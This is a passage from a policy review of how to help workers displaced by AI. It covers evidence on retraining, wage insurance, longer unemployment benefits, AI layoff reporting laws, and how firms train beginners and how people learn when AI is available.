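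One-to-one help did better than training vouchers. People who could get it earned more than those limited to basic services, by 20% over 30 months according to their survey answers and by 7% over 36 months according to official records. They spent an average of only 27 more minutes with staff. Much of that help was advice on finding work and choosing a course, so a good adviser may be worth more to a displaced worker than a voucher.

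The trial took place in a bad job market, with unemployment at about 8%, and many participants would have had trouble finding work even in a good one. About 77% had no more than a high school education, and a quarter hadn't worked in the previous five years.

### Workers who lost their jobs to imports

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers displaced by foreign competition. It combined free training with longer unemployment benefits. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) summarises a 2012 evaluation that put the programme's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. After four years, participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers, but they hadn't made up for the pay they lost while training.

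That evaluation compared people who got help with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022), by the economist Benjamin Hyman, makes a better comparison by using differences between the government investigators who decided whether each group of laid-off workers qualified. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, so similar factories could get different decisions depending on who handled their petitions. Among the roughly 300,000 workers studied, those who were approved earned $50,000 more over ten years, even though they gave up about $10,000 in pay while training.

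The extra earnings shrank each year and had disappeared by the tenth. They faded only in states where training was short, which suggests that longer courses teach more durable skills. The total gain is still large enough to overturn the earlier conclusion about the programme. The findings differ mainly because Hyman followed people for longer and compared more similar workers.

Few of the people who needed the programme got into it. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

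### Training for a particular industry

The best results come from programmes that choose an industry with unfilled jobs, ask its employers what they need and train people for those jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised trials with 6,465 participants in total, most of them on low incomes and without a degree.

| Trial | Industries | Earnings gain in second year | Latest measured gain |
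|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport, environmental clean-up | 14% | 12% (sixth to seventh year) |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three providers) | IT, health care, manufacturing, construction | 29% | Not followed further |
| Year Up | IT, business and finance | 39% | 34% (fifth year) |
| Project Quest | Health care | Slightly negative, as most were still training | 15% (eleventh year) |

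The earnings gains came mostly from better-paid jobs rather than from more people working. At Per Scholas, a New York provider that trains people for IT jobs in 15 weeks, access to the programme raised the share working in IT by more than 40 percentage points. It raised earnings by $28,661 per person over five years, at a net cost of $4,459. Year Up has a much higher net cost of $23,135 because it gives young adults six months of classes and a six-month internship, but its measured benefits over five years were still 1.66 times the cost.

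These programmes screen applicants with reading and maths tests, interviews and sometimes a drug test. The researchers held the lottery after this screening, so the people who missed out were just as motivated as the trainees, and the gains came from the training. But people who would have failed the screening may not see the same gains, and a federal programme open to all would have to take many of them.

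Employer links seem to matter as well. An employer that wouldn't normally consider someone without a degree may do so if an organisation it trusts vouches for them. Two WorkAdvance providers initially placed people in jobs first and later switched to training them first, and Katz and colleagues interpret the change in results as a sign that the training itself was crucial. Copying the model doesn't guarantee success. St. Nick's Alliance, another New York provider in the same trial, spent more per person than Per Scholas but barely raised earnings.

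These trials can't show whether the trainees took jobs that other people would have got. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment on job-search help in which this happened a good deal where unemployment was high but not where it was low. They think it is less of a problem if a programme trains people for an industry short of staff. If AI is cutting the number of junior posts in an office occupation, though, a course that prepares more people for those posts mostly changes who gets them.

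### Retraining people from exposed occupations

The trials enrolled people years before ChatGPT, so they don't show whether retraining works for someone whose job AI can partly do. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, using federal training records from 2012 to 2023. They matched each of about 108,000 trainees with a similar person from a similar occupation who had received only job-search help in the same year. The most common type of trainee came from the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations, which includes customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks.

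In the three quarters after the programme, trainees from more exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched comparison workers, a gain about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. Exposed trainees who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040, 29% less than exposed trainees overall. The researchers infer that exposed workers adjust mainly by moving away from AI-exposed work.

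In a revised version that adds 2024 data, Hyman and colleagues find that the quarterly gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute most of the rise to moves into less exposed jobs and a smaller part to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

This result looks much better than the randomised trial's, but there are a few reasons to trust it less. Caseworkers decided who got training, and they may have favoured people they expected to do well. The matched pairs had similar earnings beforehand, but pay records don't show who is good at interviews. The main sample includes only people who had earnings in every quarter observed, though the researchers got nearly the same result without that rule. Three quarters is also a short follow-up, given that the gains in Hyman's trade study faded over ten years.

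The job market probably explains part of the difference. The largest gains came when employers were struggling to fill posts, whereas unemployment was about 8% during Mathematica's trial. Retraining may therefore work worst when AI has put many office workers out of work at once, which is the situation people want it for.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) studies the same federal programme and reaches more pessimistic conclusions. It finds that many participants returned to their old field and that the programme rarely moved people into more skilled work. Their higher pay may be partly a recovery from an unusually bad spell. Results varied with participants' age, occupation and local job market, and were best where employers led the training.

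Workers who retrain because of AI may move into jobs that AI changes next. A customer service worker who spends a year learning basic coding, for example, is moving into programming, the occupation with the highest observed exposure. The 29% penalty is consistent with this concern, but it mostly reflects a period before language models were common, when exposure meant exposure to older software. Updating courses over time is a partial solution. Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills a decade later, and its trainees earned considerably more in both periods.

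Nobody has run a comparable trial with well-paid office workers. Trainees in the matched study earned about $40,000 a year before the programme, in 2010 dollars. A programmer who earned $130,000 could lose far more pay by starting again, and a 15-week course is unlikely to lead to a job at her old salary.

### Which workers could cope best

Someone with savings and skills that many employers want can manage without much help. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimate how well workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. They average four measures with equal weight:

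- the typical worker's savings and other assets that are easy to spend, minus unsecured debts
- how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, especially growing ones
- how many jobs there are in the places where its workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against the occupation

Workers in occupations that Eloundou and colleagues rated as more exposed to AI in 2023 tend to have greater capacity to adapt, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity, such as marketing managers, financial analysts and web designers. Another 6.1 million, about five million of them office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries, are in the lowest quarter for capacity. These workers' share of local jobs is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities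 and government offices employ many administrators.

Manning and Aguirre's index doesn't predict who will lose their job, and because it averages across each occupation, it misses individual differences, such as a secretary with a large inheritance or an analyst with none. Its treatment of age also fits past layoffs better than the recent evidence on AI. The index gives lower scores to occupations with many older workers because people over 55 find it harder to get rehired. But the payroll records show the harm among 22- to 25-year-olds, who have had little time to save.

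Workers with a high capacity to adapt can still lose a large share of their pay. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for people who hadn't finished high school. The graduates lost more because more of their pay depended on knowledge of one firm. A financial analyst may therefore find a new job quickly but earn much less.

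### Who pays for the courses

If one in ten of those 6.1 million workers lost their jobs, training everyone who was displaced would cost about $2.7 billion at Per Scholas's net cost per person and about $14 billion at Year Up's. A federal government could afford either sum, but the programmes that produced the gains were small and selective.

The main recent federal step was to extend Pell Grants, which go to students from low-income families, to shorter courses. Since July 2026, they can cover job training that lasts as little as eight weeks, provided that at least 70% of students finish and 70% find work. Earlier expansions give reason for caution. Katz and colleagues cite evidence that students who enrolled at for-profit colleges in the 2000s got low and perhaps negative returns. A laid-off office manager may also have earned too much to qualify for a Pell Grant.

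Other proposals fund training through employers. Economists have long argued that firms provide too little training in skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker away without having paid for the training. A levy on all firms makes the rival pay too. British employers pay 0.5% of their pay bill above £3 million and can claim the money back for apprenticeships and some shorter courses. A tax credit also encourages firms to train, but is funded from general taxation. Under either scheme, a firm can claim for training it would have provided anyway. It will usually choose to train the staff it means to keep, which does not help people it has dismissed.

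Singapore gives retraining money directly to workers. Citizens aged 25 and over have a credit for approved courses, and in 2024 the government added S$4,000 for those aged 40 or over. Workers can choose their own courses and use the credit before their jobs are at risk. But a clerk about to lose her job gets the same credit as a manager with a secure one, and she probably needs more help than the credit provides.

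The Make AI Work for Americans Act, a US Senate bill that has not become law, would have the companies that benefit most from AI finance a federal trust fund for workers. Senator Mark Kelly announced it in September 2026 in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). His collection of endorsements, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), describes spending on job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net.

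Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on revenue from the use of models. The company has also floated grants to employers who train staff and a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for AI. OpenAI has promised to certify ten million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Leibenluft complains that people who cite Trade Adjustment Assistance as a model, including AI companies, often give little thought to why it failed. A tax on AI use would fall as heavily on a hospital whose nurses dictate their notes as on an insurer that replaces its claims staff. Certificates in using AI are cheap and may help people who keep their jobs, but they aren't training for a new occupation, and they benefit the firms that sell the tools.

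### Wage insurance

Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog, the American version, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, paid workers aged 50 or over up to half of the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, and did not require them to train. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year and reach the limit after two years.

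The age limit created a natural experiment, because workers laid off at 49 and at 50 are otherwise much alike. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people on either side of it. Leibenluft reports that eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% in the two years after the layoff and total earnings by $18,000 over four years. Earnings rose mostly because people spent less time out of work. The researchers estimate that the scheme more than paid for itself, since people who return to work sooner pay more tax and draw fewer benefits.

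Wage insurance has produced strong results for a cheap policy. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that wage insurance and the trade programme's training may have had similar long-run effects in Virginia. Wage insurance doesn't take people out of work for months. It also avoids having to guess which occupation AI will change next, because the worker picks the job and an employer has already agreed to hire them.

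The main objection to wage insurance is that it pays people to accept worse jobs. The subsidy is largest for those who take the biggest pay cut, so a bookkeeper might settle for shop work when another two months of searching would have found her a job closer to her skills. The average gain in earnings suggests that this wasn't a big problem for trade-displaced workers around 50. Wage insurance might work less well for a programmer. If her pay fell from $130,000 to $90,000, a $10,000 limit would cover an eighth of her loss over two years, and raising the limit would send large payments to people who still earn more than most taxpayers.

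Wage insurance does not help graduates who never got a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure. The American scheme has been closed to new applicants since Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, and the Trump administration has proposed ending the programme permanently.

### Longer unemployment benefits

In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that people could draw benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, up from the current standard maximum of 26. The bill would also set federal minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers. Its sponsors, including the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, present it as a precaution. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger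 safety net* (2026) describes it as one of several such bills in Congress.

The 8.5% trigger is high. Only the extreme one of Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030 exceeds it, so a paralegal displaced in either of the others would get no extra weeks. An automatic trigger still has a big advantage over the trade programme, because nobody has to petition for help or wait for Congress to act during a crisis.

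Critics of longer benefits say that they lead people to take longer to find work. Supporters reply that the extra time lets people find better jobs, but the evidence for this is thin. Among the studies that Manning and Aguirre review, an extra nine weeks of benefits in Austria raised pay in the next job by 0.5%, while extensions in Germany lowered it. The stronger argument for longer benefits is that people who lose their income need money for rent. People with little in savings, including many clerical workers, have to cut their spending sharply.

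### Making employers report AI's role

Official statistics don't record why a job disappeared, so several governments want employers to report the reason. Three states now require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites a count by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts. It found that employers had blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 by the end of November, or 21% of all announced cuts, compared with 54,694 by the same point in 2025.

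California's legislature passed SB 951, one of the more detailed bills of its kind, on 31 August 2026 and sent it to the governor. According to *SB951 California*, a page on the legislation-tracking site Amendment, employers would have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, relocations or terminations caused by AI or automation to the workers, the state's employment department, local workforce boards and local governments. This would give job centres two months to send in advisers, and Mathematica's trial suggests that advisers are the part of the system that works. The notices would also give the state a record of which occupations were losing jobs.

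The law relies on employers to report the cause of layoffs, so a firm can avoid giving notice on those terms by blaming a reorganisation. It also wouldn't capture the fall in hiring, since it would count only layoffs.

New York's approach could catch some of that. Businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Both houses passed the bill in June, and its sponsors were still calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). But many managers, like the owner of the 50-person firm in the earlier example, don't know what those effects are.

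A bipartisan pair of senators has been pushing for better federal data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Researchers would probably learn more from matching payroll records to a regular survey of which firms use AI, as Denmark does, than from asking each employer to name the cause of its job losses. Matching records would also avoid assigning blame.

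### Whether help should depend on the cause

Reporting laws call for an explanation of job losses, but a programme that pays only people displaced by AI would have to decide in each case whether AI was the cause. The Century Foundation has proposed extending Trade Adjustment Assistance to jobs lost to technology. The Department of Labor would keep a list of affected occupations, and workers would submit details of their own cases. Because exposure ratings differ, it would be disputed which occupations belong on the list, and a paralegal's right to a year of support could depend on which model did the rating.

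The trade programme required workers to prove that imports were the major cause of their layoff. In its first six years, workers filed 26 petitions and the government approved none. It is much harder to show that a bank cut its back office because of a language model than to show that a shoe factory closed because of imports, since interest rates, offshoring and an earlier hiring spree could each explain the bank's cuts.

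Limiting support to workers displaced by AI also raises a question of fairness. If an analyst on $110,000 and a shop assistant on $30,000 lost their jobs in the same week, one to AI and the other because the shop's lease ran out, only the analyst would get help. Leibenluft therefore argues for better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those whose whole occupation is shrinking. This would cost more, since most people who lose a job in an ordinary year are not displaced by AI. President Nixon made a similar proposal in 1973, to replace the trade programme with better unemployment benefits for everyone. Congress kept the programme and loosened its rules, then cut it back in 1981 after a surge of claims.

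## Education and the route into a first office job

Wage insurance and longer benefits do little for a graduate who has never had a job. Firms used to give beginners much of the work that AI does well. A firm that hires fewer beginners for this reason saves money now, but in ten years it may be short of experienced staff. Employment records can't show such a shortage yet, because a graduate who missed out on an office job in 2023 would have only three years' experience today. The concern is based on economic models and on experiments on how people learn when AI is available.

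### Routine work as payment for training

In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano argues that firms teach beginners general skills because beginners do useful work while they learn. Firms do this despite the risk, described by the economist Gary Becker, that competitors will hire the beginners away. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, pay her much less, and recover the cost of training her before she leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, she has little to offer in exchange for her training.

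Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when training is still profitable by comparing the output of a fully trained worker with that of a beginner who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the trained worker produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much, training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

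A simplified version of the argument shows where e comes from. Suppose that a trainee's output depends only on what she knows, that the firm keeps all of it during training, and that she can leave at any time and earn what her knowledge is worth. The firm then has to teach her gradually, so that staying is always worth at least as much to her as leaving. If training lasts T years and both sides discount the future at a rate r, her output after t years can be at most e^(−r(T − t)) times that of a trained worker, X. The firm's total gain, valued at the start, is:

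gain = T × e^(−rT) × X

The gain is largest when training lasts 1/r years, where r is the annual discount rate. The trainee then starts at 1/e, or 37%, of a trained worker's output. If AI alone produces less than that, the firm can train people as before. If AI produces more, the firm must teach the trainee enough on her first day to outproduce the AI, which leaves it less to teach in exchange for her work. Training then lasts ln(ratio)/r years, where the ratio is the trained worker's output divided by the AI's. The table uses a discount rate of 20% a year and keeps the trained worker's output fixed.

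| Trained worker's output, as a multiple of the AI-beating beginner's | Years of training | Firm's gain, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 5.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 94% |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 73% |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 41% |

The gain falls slowly at first and then quickly. If recruiting and supervising a trainee costs half the maximum gain, the firm would still hire her at a ratio of 1.5 but not at 1.2.

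AI can also raise the ratio by making trained people more productive. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between AI's effect on the least a trainee must know and its effect on the most she can eventually produce. To find out which effect is larger, a firm would have to measure what a trained person produces with AI and what AI produces alone. That is hard in a law firm, where partners, associates and software all work on the same case.

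### Who beginners learn from

The number of junior jobs may matter less than who supervises the people in them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which each expert needs several novices to do routine tasks, and a novice becomes as skilled as the expert she works beside. Novices would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow, because a lender can't repossess tacit knowledge, so they can offer only their labour.

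When machines take over some of the routine tasks, each leading expert needs fewer novices, and the rest go to weaker mentors. Output rises at once, because the machines do those tasks better and the released novices allow more experts to run a team. But the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would have been. If each expert had n novices and machines replace Δ of them, output after t periods, relative to an economy without the new machines, is:

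(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/n)^(−(1 − θ)) × (1 − Δ/n)^(θt)

Here m/h is a machine's productivity relative to a novice's, and θ is larger when experts differ more in skill. Ide illustrates the formula with n = 1.7, Δ = 0.5, m/h = 2 and θ = 0.5. Output jumps by 68%, but the gain disappears after three periods, or about 30 years at the discount rate he uses, and output then keeps falling further behind. He chose these numbers to draw a curve, so they aren't a forecast. The example shows that a country could lose expertise even if every graduate still finds a junior job.

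The model's result can reverse if AI frees enough of the experts' time. A partner who used to run two cases with three juniors on each might run four cases with two juniors on each, training eight people instead of six. Ide thinks this is unlikely when AI is only slightly better than a novice, or when supervising the remaining novices takes up most of the expert's time. He argues that the evidence so far fits displacement better, citing the fall in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. That fall doesn't show who trains the juniors who are still hired. The only evidence that graduates are moving to weaker firms is a few press reports.

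Some routine work teaches nothing, and in an extension of the model, automating it does no harm to training. The model doesn't show which tasks these are, for example whether checking references in a long document trains a lawyer's judgement. The main model also assumes that novices learn only from people, although AI may pass on know-how too. In the call centre that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, workers who had used the AI assistant were still faster during outages than they had been before they started using it.

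There is better evidence that early workplaces matter. Ide cites Spanish records in which people who happened to start at larger firms earned more for years afterwards. Ide also cites a study in which economists who graduated when the job market was weak started at lower-ranked institutions and later produced less research. At one large American company, younger software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and went on to write better code. None of these studies involves AI. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) applies Lave and Wenger's theory of learning to software development. In that theory, newcomers learn by starting with small, low-stakes tasks and moving gradually to central ones, so they would lose their starting point if AI did the small tasks.

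### What to study

Frank and colleagues, who used unemployment records to question the timing of AI's effects, also tested whether students should avoid subjects AI is good at, such as writing and programming. Using about 3 million American course syllabi, they scored how closely each course's learning objectives resembled the O*NET tasks that language models can do. They averaged these scores by university, field of study and year, and matched them to the LinkedIn profiles of about 1.26 million graduates.

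For first jobs that started before December 2022, the coursework exposure score made almost no difference to how long graduates searched or what they earned. After that date, graduates with more exposed coursework found jobs very slightly faster. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a search about 0.02 standard deviations shorter.

Frank and colleagues also report higher pay for these graduates when they entered highly exposed jobs, but their coefficients show only that a small pay disadvantage nearly disappeared. In jobs one standard deviation more exposed than average, each extra standard deviation of exposed coursework was associated with pay 0.020 standard deviations lower before December 2022 and 0.005 lower afterwards. The pay figures are also estimates by Revelio Labs, based mainly on job title, employer and location, so two graduates who start in the same post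 are assigned nearly the same pay whatever they studied.

The finding on job search length has a design flaw, because graduates who search for longer are more likely to start work after ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis by year of graduation. Exposed coursework was still associated with shorter searches, but the extra benefit for people entering highly exposed jobs disappeared. The sample also leaves out anyone who found no job within three years. Students choose their own courses, so the shorter searches may come from differences between the students rather than from the coursework.

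The researchers gave a 2023 graduate the average score of her programme's syllabi from 2014 to 2017, the last year in the data. The data therefore include no courses on using ChatGPT and no changes that universities have made in response to it. They can show only that programmes which taught a lot of writing, coding and information search before language models became common didn't leave their graduates worse off later. This is a reason to keep teaching those subjects, but it gives little guidance on how to teach them now. Frank and colleagues recommend putting more weight on checking and directing AI's output.

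Blaming AI for a weak job market may put students off training that still pays. Recent computer science graduates, for example, have had higher unemployment than graduates in many other fields. If high interest rates and overhiring caused much of that, a student who avoids computing because of AI is reacting to a problem that may pass before she graduates.

*AI exposure and the future of work* (Upjohn Institute, 2025), by Erik Vasilauskas and Mike Horrigan, uses O*NET occupational data to measure how important 16 tasks susceptible to AI are in each occupation. It combines these measures with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections for 2023 to 2033. Most exposed occupations that need a degree, such as accountants, engineers and information security analysts, are projected to grow. Exposed clerical jobs, such as payroll clerks and data entry, are projected to shrink. Jobs that need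 some college or a two-year degree could grow or shrink, depending on whether AI helps with their main tasks or takes over those tasks.

The growth comes from the Bureau's projections, which assume that technology changes occupations gradually, so the study isn't independent evidence that accountants' jobs are safe. An occupation can also grow while taking on fewer beginners. For a school leaver, the contrast with data entry and payroll work is more useful. A course that leads only to those jobs is a poor investment even if technology changes occupations as gradually as the Bureau assumes.

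### Learning with AI at hand

Beginners who do get hired will mostly learn their job with AI available. To test how this affects learning, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

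The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
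| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked one or two questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The last group was the slowest and learned the least. People in the group without AI made more mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by fixing them. But participants chose how to work, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers, and the groups were very small. The quiz also came straight after the task, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says the study can't show whether the gap lasts.

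Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite average effect. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write a short essay on it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. In the second week everyone wrote without AI, and graders rated the work of students who had earlier been allowed AI 0.24 standard deviations higher.

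The two trials differ in what people had to learn. Middlebury students needed to understand facts and mechanisms, and a chatbot can explain those well. The engineers needed a skill that comes partly from getting code wrong and working out why. They were also told to work as fast as possible, which encourages people to let the AI do the work.

People also used AI in different ways. Half of the 24 engineers in the table relied on the assistant to write or repair their code. At Middlebury, 61% of the students who used AI worked with it mainly as a tutor, 9% mostly had it write for them, and 27% did some of both. The students who had AI write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but that advantage was gone a week later. This group was probably only about seven people, since about 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, and that is too few to say much about. Most students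 already believed that the effect of AI on learning depends on how they use it, so telling them this may not change much.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) describes a trial at Texas A&M University that asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to study how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 0.56 out of 1 on the final exam, against 0.48 for the others. Skill in prompting AI and checking its answers predicted who gained most, while grades and earlier knowledge of the subject did not. Beginners with little of that skill gained much less.

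There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Anand and Idan say in one place that students rated that skill themselves, and in another that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. The students were also learning about language models, which may be easier for people who are good at using chatbots. Twenty people dropped out of the group without AI and nine from the group with it, and the scores cover only those who stayed. Giving beginners a map of the topics to cover raised their average score from 0.38 to 0.45, a gain of borderline statistical significance, while an extra hour of study a day had no effect.

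All these trials last hours or days, far less than the years an apprenticeship takes. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick repairs. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who scored one standard deviation higher on these signs gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

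Users who had reached elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. Among recent entrants to the main university contest, those whose practice shifted more towards the signs of AI use tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though this link is only marginally significant. Yao interprets this to mean that qualifying rounds without AI let through people who use AI to help them practise and keep out those who let AI do the practice. Other explanations also fit the records, because solving a problem on the first attempt can equally be a sign of talent or of choosing easy problems.

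Yao also summarises longer experiments by other researchers. In a Turkish high school study by Bastani and colleagues, an ordinary chatbot raised students' grades on maths practice by 48% but lowered their grades on an exam taken without it by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the loss. In a three-month trial with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly, which may mean that some learned from using AI while others relied on it instead of learning. A firm that looked only at drafts written with AI would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

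### Proposals for schools, universities and employers

The best-supported proposal is to change how teachers test students. According to Yao, a committee on AI in teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested in 2026 that courses could allow unlimited AI on assignments if the main assessment forbids it. The maths study supports this, because the students' practice grades did not show what they had failed to learn. Students who expect an exam without AI also have a reason to use AI as a tutor. But the committee was advising one university's teachers, and none of these studies compared courses with and without such exams. An exam without AI also does not test the skill that Anand and Idan found so important, so students would ideally sit one exam with AI and one without.

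AI literacy, meaning the ability to use AI well and judge its output, has the most political support. In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 made promoting it in schools federal policy. There is little evidence for it. Anand and Idan propose short training in prompting and checking, but their trial, whose participants were university students, didn't test such training. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study were all at least somewhat familiar with AI coding tools, yet half of those whose use of the assistant was classified relied on it in ways that taught them little. A reason to understand the code would probably help them more than lessons on prompting.

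Rayo would rather have universities teach general principles from several disciplines, so that graduates start work already able to do more than AI does alone. This would move part of the training from the firm to the university, and the student or the taxpayer would pay for it. Garicano wants students to practise judging when AI is wrong. Neither cites a trial of such a curriculum.

A degree apprenticeship combines a job with study for a degree, and the employer or a public fund pays the fees. Britain introduced these apprenticeships in 2015, and employers can use their training levy to pay for them. They suit the problem Garicano and Rayo describe, because the fund pays for general skills that a worker might take to a rival. The nearest good evidence is the Year Up trial, in which a similar mix of study and work raised earnings by about a third, but employers in its industries were looking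 for staff. An apprenticeship still needs an employer that wants a beginner, so the scheme may shrink in the occupations where graduates are struggling.

Governments could also pay firms to keep junior posts. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds firms up to 90% of a worker's wages during certified training. In the simplified model, at a ratio of 1.2, a firm gains 41% of the maximum from a trainee and spends the equivalent of 50% on recruiting and supervising her, so a subsidy worth 9% of the maximum would cover the difference. As AI closes the gap with trained workers, the subsidy has to cover nearly the whole cost of recruitment and supervision, and the case for training people in that work also weakens.

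A subsidy for junior posts, like a training levy, would partly pay firms for what they would have done anyway. In Ide's model, the subsidy should also depend on the quality of the mentor, because paying for every junior post could keep hiring up while graduates learned from people with little to teach. He suggests subsidies for posts with strong mentors, public support for training similar to a medical residency, and taxes or limits on some tools that automate beginners' work. Officials would have to judge which partners at a law firm are good teachers, for example, and the firms know far more about that than officials do.

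Firms could share the cost without government. Garicano suggests consortiums in which competitors train beginners together, so that a firm that loses a trainee to one rival gains one from another. Trainees could instead accept lower pay for some years after training. Kellogg Insight notes that this puts the cost on the apprentice, who at 22 would give up part of her future salary for a skill that AI might learn before she has finished paying for it.
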